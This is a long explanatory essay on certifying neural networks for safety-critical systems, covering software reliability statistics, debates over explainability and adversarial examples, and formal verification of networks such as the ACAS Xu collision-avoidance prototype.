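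Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But other doubts then limit what these tests can show, such as whether the simulation matches real use and whether the "oracle" (the person or program that marks each test as passed or failed) is always right. They also pointed out that they had never claimed a fixed ceiling on what testing can show, although others often said they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can collect.

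### How aircraft software gets its certificate

Certifiers of flight-control programs rely mostly on examining how developers designed and built the software. Nobody has measured a rate of one failure per billion hours before certifying such a program. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for the much less critical Level D. Engineers do much of the work by reading the requirements, specifications and code to check them, and tracing each part of one to its source in another.

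For a long time it was unclear how such work could justify a number like 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini, who were among the critics, paraphrased the position of DO-178B, the guidance's predecessor, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it, accepting some other, insufficient method. Some people called this a caricature. Others cited Littlewood and Strigini's arguments to defend the status quo, which evidently annoyed the pair.

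An answer came from the same two critics and a colleague. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that examining a design does not estimate a failure rate at all. It supports confidence that the software has no faults of the dangerous kind. Let p be the probability that this is so, and let q be the probability that the software fails on any one flight if it does have such a fault. The probability of surviving n flights is then

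p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If p is 0.95, the software will survive any number of flights with probability at least 95%. Moderate confidence can therefore support a strong claim about the long run. Testing alone cannot support such a claim, because however long a clean test record is, it cannot rule out a fault that occurs slightly less than once in that amount of testing.

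A 5% chance of a dangerous fault is still uncomfortable, and here testing has a job. After r flights without failure, the probability of surviving t more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r + t)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r].

Nobody knows q. Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by choosing whichever value gives the most pessimistic answer. ("Bayesian" means that the calculation starts from a stated prior confidence and updates it on the evidence.) Suppose the aim is to survive ten times as many flights as the tests covered:

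| Prior confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults | Worst-case probability of surviving ten times the test period |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | no guarantee |

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, given strong prior confidence, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. A tester with no prior knowledge, who treated all failure rates as equally likely, would put the chance of 10n more failure-free hours at one in eleven, or 9%.

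The table also shows that nearly all of the 96% was there before the first test. The tests make it unlikely that the software is faulty enough to fail soon.

Even with a tenfold gain, a billion hours of service would require 100 million hours of testing, so certifiers need a second method, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type accumulates its billion hours gradually. In the first year a small fleet might fly 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing would support. The first year's flying then supports the second year's larger fleet, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, objects that the earliest users bear the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but reply that the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and falls over time. Koopman accepts bootstrapping only when it also rests on prior confidence in the design,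 not on tests and accumulated mileage alone.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped the assumption that test runs are independent. They found that if an assessor starts testing with less than a certain minimum of confidence, a run of successes will eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some cases a perfect record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. One likely reason is that an unbroken run of successes is also what an assessor would expect if all the tests were in effect the same test. Each failure also greatly increases the amount of further testing needed.

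### Where prior confidence comes from

The question is then how to estimate p. One source of evidence is the record of a development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eighteen successes give 95%, and 98 give 99%. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini found this disappointing for two reasons. "Success" here means that a product really was ultra-reliable, which takes years of service to find out, and nobody could measure how similar a new program was to the old ones.

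Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements, and they trace the software-related accidents to the requirements. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard that a single faulty angle sensor posed. This record is good evidence that examining a design works for conventional software, though certifiers did not have it when they approved the first such aircraft. The 2014 theory is a proposed explanation of why the practice works. Rushby and his colleagues suggested asking certifiers what values of p they would assign.

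Now suppose the component is a network that labels photographs. Its developers cannot put p at 95%, because they know it makes mistakes, as even the most accurate networks do on ordinary images. If some of those mistakes can cause a catastrophe, p is zero and the term that does not shrink with n disappears. Because p concerns only dangerous faults, it can be above zero only if something else in the system keeps the mistakes from doing harm.

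A weaker form of the inference does not require perfection. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the prior is a claim that the failure rate is below some value g with probability θ, together with a lower limit on the rate. If θ is high enough, an autonomous vehicle could need only a feasible amount of failure-free test driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists extensions of this work for classifiers, staged deployment and software that changes during its life. For changing software, safe operation before an update can count towards confidence afterwards if the update is no worse. The paper also cites cases in which no feasible amount of road testing would be enough.

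But a trained network lacks the usual basis for θ. Reviewers of a flight-control program can compare its code with a written specification, but nobody has a specification that states which lists of 150,528 numbers show a pedestrian. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue more generally in *Safe AI* that certification has assumed complete specifications and well-defined operating conditions, and that machine-learning systems in open surroundings have neither. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers of such systems have to fall back on black-box methods, such as random testing and robustness checks, that "deliver very low confidence".

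Step 2 therefore needs rewording. At the reliability required of systems whose failure can kill, tests are enough only when combined with independent knowledge of how the component works. That knowledge can come from a known Lipschitz constant or a reviewed design, so tests may be enough even for a component whose outputs change abruptly, if its design has been reviewed. For a neural network, a known Lipschitz constant is too weak to help, so tests are enough only if engineers can get that knowledge by reviewing the design.

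## Explanation: what it means to understand a component

A design review produces confidence only if the reviewers understand the design. According to step 3 of the argument for exclusion, nobody can understand a trained network well enough to review it this way. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an explanation, and people in this debate use the word to mean at least three things.

### Reasons, mechanisms and predictive theories

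Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on below 19 degrees. Someone who asks why the heater came on this morning wants a *reason*, which is that the room was at 17 degrees. Someone who asks how the thermostat works wants its *mechanism*, which is a sensor, a comparison in the code and a relay. An engineer who has to vouch for the thermostat wants a *predictive theory*, a general statement that also covers untried inputs, such as "the heater is on whenever the reading is below 19".

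For a thermostat, one line of code supplies all of these, so there is no need to distinguish them. With a neural network, having one does not guarantee having the others. The mechanism is completely available, since anyone with the file can look up every weight. For this reason, Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, think "black box" is not quite the right term. Researchers fully understand the mathematical operations but struggle to connect millions of numbers to concepts such as "cat" or "dog". Some tools, such as saliency maps, also offer a kind of reason by highlighting the parts of an image that contributed most to its label.

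Safety assurance requires a theory that predicts how a component will behave on inputs it has not yet received. A reason for a decision covers only that decision, and is usually given afterward. Knowing the component's mechanism helps only if someone can derive general statements from it. The theory has to cover a whole class of inputs at once, because running a network on a particular image tests only that image. It also has to establish that the outputs for that class are right, which requires an independent account of the right answer.

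A theory can be predictive while explaining very little. Knowing a Lipschitz constant reveals almost nothing about how a pressure gauge works, but it was enough to bound the gauge's error everywhere using 100 tests.

### The complaint before 2013

Engineers were complaining about opaque networks long before adversarial examples had a name. Luke Muehlhauser collected many of their remarks in a 2013 essay, MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the safety of advanced AI.)

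The engineers he quotes describe different problems. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that inspecting a network's weights and connections tells developers little about why it produced a certain result. Kurd wrote in 2005 that a network's behaviour is scattered across weights that mean little to an observer, so people often cannot fully understand or predict what it will do. Nusser was concerned only with prediction. He wrote in 2009 that safety specialists distrust networks even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on all possible combinations of inputs. The argument for excluding networks from safety-critical systems depends on Nusser's objection, which would hold even if every weight had an obvious meaning.

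The essay also quotes John Fox on what AI developers lack. He wrote in 1993 that many branches of engineering moved beyond purely empirical testing once they had strong design theories, with which designers "can confidently predict failure modes" before they build anything.

Muehlhauser mentioned Taylor's 2005 methods for extracting readable rules from a network so that engineers can analyse them for safety, but he considered such methods fairly primitive. They are also inherently limited, because the analysis applies to the extracted rules, which the network may not always follow.

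He had doubts about the common view himself. A logical program with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic model with 200 nodes, but whether that advantage remains at 100,000 of each is much less clear. Some of what people call transparency may also come from the software they use to inspect a system rather than from the system itself.

One reader of the essay suspected that transparency had become an end in itself, when the original goal was safety. He suggested building systems in layers with a check in each layer, or choosing tasks whose results are easy to check, such as sorting, since it is easier to confirm that a list is in order than to sort it. Another reader thought that thorough testing from outside is enough, and that showing reviewers the source code does harm because they see what the program is supposed to do and drop tests they would otherwise have run.

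The best answer to that second reader was the example of quicksort, a sorting method. Quicksort picks one item from a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorts each group the same way. On a randomly ordered list of a million items, it makes about 25 million comparisons. Someone who tried it on 1,000 such lists would find it fast every time. But if the item it picks is always the smallest one left, one of the two groups is always empty, and the number of comparisons rises to about 500 billion. In the simplest version, which picks the first item, this happens when the list is already in order.

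So quicksort has something very like adversarial examples: inputs that random testing almost never finds but an attacker can easily construct. Programmers use it anyway, knowing which inputs make it slow, how slow it gets, and how to protect against them, for example by choosing the pivot at random. They learned this by analysing the algorithm and could not have learned it from any amount of random testing.

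### A readable classifier that is just as fragile

The digit experiments of 2013 separate opacity from adversarial vulnerability, though people often mention the two together as if one caused the other. A linear classifier for these digits computes ten scores, each a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values. It has 7,840 weights, and anyone can print the 784 weights for "seven" as a picture to see which pixels count for a seven and which count against it. The multi-layer networks can't be read this directly.

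The table gives Szegedy and colleagues' results for both types. The last column shows the average distortion (root-mean-square change per pixel) that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. The weight penalty is a term in the loss that keeps the weights small.

| Classifier | Weights directly readable? | Error on new digits | Distortion at zero accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, light weight penalty | yes | 7.4% | 0.062 |
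| Linear, medium penalty | yes | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very heavy penalty | yes | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | no | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | no | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Network built on an autoencoder | no | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Being able to read a classifier's weights evidently does not make it robust. The most accurate linear classifier is about as fragile as the ordinary multi-layer networks, and more fragile than the network built on an autoencoder (a network that first learns to reproduce its input). Heavier penalties made the linear classifier harder to attack but also less accurate.

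It does let an engineer know exactly how fragile the classifier is. Suppose the winning label a leads a rival b by m points, and let w_a and w_b be their lists of weights. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap has Euclidean length

m / ‖w_a − w_b‖,

leaving aside the limits at black and white. With a lead of 3 points and a difference in weights of length 2, the distance is 1.5. Spread over 784 pixels, this is a distortion of 1.5/√784, or about 0.054, close to the figures in the table. An engineer can work this out for each of the nine rivals and take the smallest. For the multi-layer networks, the 2013 team had only their approximate search.

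The linear classifier mislabels 7.4% of new digits, and even someone who understands it completely cannot tell from its weights which ones. The weights determine the classifier's answer, but they contain no independent definition of a seven, for example, that could be used to check it.

### Features that people cannot see

Image networks may be so hard to explain in human terms because they use patterns that people cannot see. Drawing on an experiment, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often alter such patterns, which help to predict the label, rather than adding meaningless noise.

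The team define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is *robustly* useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Such a feature can be highly predictive even though people can't see it. Suppose that every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of about 0.1 per pixel. A single pixel is weak evidence of which animal is shown. But the sum of the differences from mid-grey averages +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, and random variation moves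 it by only about 10, so it distinguishes the two almost perfectly. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels, lowers the sum by 200, to a typical value for a dog, while a person still sees a cat.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, until an ordinary network gave it a different label. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

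If the perturbations had been meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing about real frogs. When the team chose the new labels at random, the network labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they changed the labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a frog. A network that learned from what was visible in the images would then have called real dogs frogs, but the new network still labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

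The result also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one digit-recognition network worked on another trained on a separate set of images. If both networks use the same hidden patterns, changing those patterns will cause errors in both.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks depend on features people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For example, a saliency map may correctly highlight a dog's muzzle but leave out the pattern that decided the label. Their conclusion bears directly on step 3.

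Critics soon narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that work on only one network and from which a new network learns nothing. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are defects of one network. Their point was that removing such defects would leave the useful but fragile features in place.

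Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the hidden features are useful for anything except learning from labels. They also trained networks by other methods, such as filling in masked parts of a picture or removing noise from it, and checked how well a simple classifier could use what those networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached 79% of its full-image accuracy when the images contained only visible features, but the worst reached only 31% when they contained only hidden features. Li and colleagues therefore regard the hidden features as shortcuts specific to learning from labels. That may well be right, but a network in a car's camera has usually learned from labels, so it will have learned the shortcuts.

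*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an explanation in human terms might get closer to what the network computes than Ilyas and colleagues expected.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If explanations of opaque networks are unreliable, engineers could instead build models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She observes that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. This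 is especially serious for safety because the inputs that matter most are rare, and an approximation can be wrong on all of them while still agreeing with the model on nearly all inputs.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS used race because their model did. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model based on those two could produce similar scores without using race. Saliency maps can also look nearly identical for different labels. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight essentially the same parts of a photograph of a dog.

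Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. By her account, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and predicts no better than three if-then rules about age and past crimes. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from being able to interpret the results and correct the data.

These examples are persuasive for tables with meaningful columns, where an engineer can exclude neural networks and lose little. A camera image, however, has no column for "pedestrian". Rudin says that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that deep learning has major advantages in vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. A readable model also leaves the same gap as the linear digit classifier did. Someone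 who has read the three rules knows what they will predict for every defendant, but not which defendants the police will arrest again.

### The reply from medicine

Medicine provides the strongest case against demanding explanations. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. Patients accept these drugs because experience and trials show that they help.

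Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make a breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted this. Drug developers choose candidates based on theories about disease, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Defenders of opaque systems say that where theory is this unreliable, a hospital should judge a diagnostic network by its accuracy in careful trials and use it only for the task those trials covered. A hospital that prefers a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss illnesses that the more accurate one would have caught.

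One much-discussed case supports both sides. A network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The records were accurate. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have sent asthmatics home. The researchers chose a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network was right about what it had learned to predict, and that the mistake would have been to use it for something else. Still, testing on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the ranking. Only someone who could see the role of asthma in the model and knew how hospitals treat it could have foreseen the failure.

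Medical writers have since moved towards distinguishing AI that advises a clinician from AI that acts on its own. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* grants that explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argues that they can still make a clinician and machine more accurate together. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. An imperfect explanation may help a clinician catch an error before she makes the final decision, whereas a car that brakes by itself acts without anyone checking its reasons.

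The medical argument is hard to apply to aircraft or reactors mainly because they must fail far less often. A large clinical trial can show that something fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but no trial can come close to demonstrating the much lower rates that aviation authorities require. Trials can therefore replace a predictive theory where people tolerate failures that are frequent enough to count, as they do with medicines and doctors, but aircraft still require some kind of understanding.

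### From explaining failures to predicting them

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", the 2013 paper that reported the discovery of adversarial examples, begins with an experiment on the meaning of single units in a network. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. These images usually share some feature, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activate random mixtures of units have just as much in common, so a shared feature is not enough to show that a single unit detects it. They also pointed out that such collections describe a network's behaviour on a particular set of images and do not explain its behaviour on others.

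By 2021 researchers had much better pictures of what units and layers respond to, from lines in the early layers to textures and objects in the later ones. But Rudner and Toner judged that these pictures do not help anyone evaluate whether a network is likely to be accurate or reliable. They thought it unclear when, or even if, deep networks would become truly interpretable, and advised using simpler models where possible.

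Crawford and colleagues (2026) come closer to a theory of failures, at least for small perturbations. They train four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and check whether an adversarial example also changes their outputs. If it does, the perturbation has probably altered a feature of the data. If it does not, the example exploits a defect of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, when each pixel value could change by at most one brightness level, about 64% of the successful attacks scored at or near the "bug" end of their scale. With changes of up to eight levels, only 0.2% did.

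Engineers can use the distinction between bugs and features. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the examples designed to be bugs went back to their correct label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. A training method that looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much cut the share of bugs at one brightness level from 64% to 28%, but left the features of the data as easy to alter as before. Adversarial training made those features about four times harder to alter.

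These are general statements about how a kind of network fails, and they held across thousands of images. But the method sorts failures only after an attack has produced them, and it compares outputs without interpreting any weights. Crawford and colleagues also warn that their central assumption may not hold for designs whose training runs turn out very differently. An engineer cannot use the method to find out which street scenes a camera network will misread.

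Step 3 is therefore wrong about mechanisms, which can be inspected, and only partly right about reasons, which existing tools supply unreliably. It is right about what assurance requires, since none of these methods yields a theory of where a trained image network will fail. Such a theory would not have to come from interpreting weights, because a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region even if nobody knows what the weights mean.

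## Proof: what can be verified about a network

People disagree about whether proofs that cover whole regions of inputs are feasible for neural networks. In *AI Transparency*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Zohar Jackson claimed that the only way to prove a neural network safe is to search all its possible inputs, which would take far too long. He reasoned that a single weight can make the difference between a safe system and an unsafe one. He called the claim a personal intuition that might well be wrong.

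Jackson is right that exhaustive search is hopeless for images. If each pixel in a 784-pixel scanned digit can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, possible images, all of which look identical to a person. But for a linear classifier, one line of arithmetic can check them all. None of these changes has a Euclidean length above 0.11, and in the earlier worked example the nearest change of label was 1.5 away, so all the images get the same label. A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) takes all the weights as given and reasons about the function they define, so it doesn't have to find a decisive weight. Rectifiers make this reasoning harder in a multi-layer network, but it is still possible.

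### A proof by hand

Here is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is a network that takes an input x and outputs its absolute value, y. Suppose that safety requires y to stay at or below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The network meets this requirement because y is never more than 1 in that range, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights alone.

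The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. If x is between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so their sum y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x, so they allow h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would need x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. These cases cover every permitted x, so the requirement holds. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits any case whose bound is too loose, and continues until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

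Sloped bounds can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, leaving y ≤ 1.

Katz and colleagues instead search for a violation. Their solver, Reluplex, writes the network as a list of equations, adds the statement that the requirement fails, and looks for numbers that satisfy the whole list. If it can show that no such numbers exist, the requirement holds. Without rectifiers, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, would do this quickly. Reluplex extends it by giving each rectifier two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allowing their values to break the rule that relates them.

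For example, the solver can check whether y can be 0.5 or more when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the output of h₁ to 0.5. A rectifier can't turn 0 into 0.5, so the solver also raises the input of h₁ to 0.5. That forces x to 0.5 and the input of h₂ to −0.5, for which an output of 0 is correct. All the constraints now hold, so y can be 0.5 or more, as it is when x = 0.5.

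If the solver has to repair the same rectifier five times, it splits the problem into one case where the rectifier is on and one where it is off. With n rectifiers there can be 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Jackson's pessimism is therefore reasonable for the worst case. In practice, though, Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the rectifiers before the bounds settled the rest.

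### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". Its designers first kept the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. For an early prototype, they replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has 300 rectifiers and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

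Because these inputs have plain physical meanings, engineers can write requirements as inequalities. One of the ten requirements that Katz and colleagues tested is that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both flying at more than 950 feet per second. The solver proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in under eight hours total.

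Six of the ten requirements held in every network tested. A seventh held in 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the eighth requirement. The last two were false. One failed in 35 of 36 networks, which the researchers judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The other failure showed a disagreement with the lookup table, which the researchers said retraining would address. Although 300 rectifiers allow about 10⁹⁰ cases, the requirement that needed the most splits took about 1.5 million splits in total across 41 networks.

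The solver also certified robustness around individual input points. For one point, it proved that the advisory stays the same if each input value changes by up to 0.025 on the network's scale, and it found an adversarial example with changes of up to 0.05. For another, it took four hours to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.1.

These proofs refute the first claim in step 4 of the argument for exclusion, that testing and understanding are the only ways to get assurance. They provided assurance without anyone having to know what any of the 300 rectifiers represented.

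However, avoiding a collision is not one of the ten requirements. Each concerns a single output, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the motion together. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

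Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which a network would have given the advisory that led to the near-collision. They repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If a chain of these positions reached back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, the system could let an ordinary encounter end in a near-collision.

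To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They could then run a network on every rounded input that came up. This exhaustive search is practical here because there are so few inputs, and it works for a network of any size or design.

Bak and Tran found the first chain within a minute. When they replayed it on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft again came too close. In one case, a faster intruder was overtaking an aircraft that was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the aircraft back into it. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If it is the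 cause, the fault lies in how the designers encoded the input, not in a steep slope inside the network.

Random simulation is poor at finding such cases. Developers had earlier evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, and the protected aircraft was flying no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those near-collisions. The backward search found a near-collision with the protected aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

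They did prove that the rounded system is safe, under the same assumptions, when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, so a designer who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounded version in the aircraft.

These problems were found in an early prototype, and its designers could presumably fix many of them. Katz and colleagues' proofs also remain correct, since they concerned only the network and the near-collisions arose in the larger system.

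### Certificates for larger networks

Solving a network exactly gets slower as it grows, so for image networks researchers often settle for cheaper certificates that may understate how robust the network is. The cheapest uses the Lipschitz constant L, the limit on a network's steepness. Suppose that the winning score a leads every rival by at least m, and that a perturbation r changes a by Δa and some rival b by Δb. The whole list of scores then moves by at least √(Δa² + Δb²), which cannot exceed L‖r‖. The lead shrinks by Δb − Δa, which is never more than √2 × √(Δa² + Δb²). It therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖, and the label cannot change as long as

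‖r‖ < m / (√2 × L).

For AlexNet this radius was too small to be useful, but designers can constrain every layer during training so that L is at most 1. A lead of 0.5 then guarantees a radius of 0.35, and computing it takes one subtraction and one division per image. The constraint also limits which functions the network can learn.

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to know L. The system makes many copies of an image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is more than one half, then the result of the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

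σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that shifting the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that p cannot fall far. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and that 1,000 copies all get the same label. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.62. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is an average change of about three brightness levels per value.

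So smoothing turns a network's tolerance of random noise, which was already considerable in the 2013 experiments, into a guarantee against deliberately chosen perturbations. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network on its own. It also has a small chance of being wrong, and the system has to run the network 1,000 times for each image.

Researchers summarise such results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change up to a stated size alters the label. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits these two limits can be close. *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (Matheson, 2019) describes an MIT team's method that uses mixed-integer programming, another way of handling the on and off cases. For every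 image, the method either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the size limit. On one digit network, it found adversarial examples for about 4% of the test images.

Networks that process photographs are much harder to verify. The table lists some of the networks used in the yearly verification competition VNN-COMP, which give an idea of how large the networks under study have become. They are taken from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

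| Network | Inputs | Parameters | What a tool has to prove or refute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | The ten requirements |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 per pixel value |
| Indoor object classifier | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | The label survives tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes |
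| VGG-16, ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion on the list shows only that someone posed questions about it, some of which concern a single pixel. Fewer than half of the teams voted to count it in the main ranking. Transformers are hard to verify, so researchers cut the vision transformers down to two or three layers and permitted only an eighth of the usual change to each image. These small transformers label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

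The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main ranking, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on the combination from the worked example, linear bounds with branch and bound, which they run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following round, in Lisbon.

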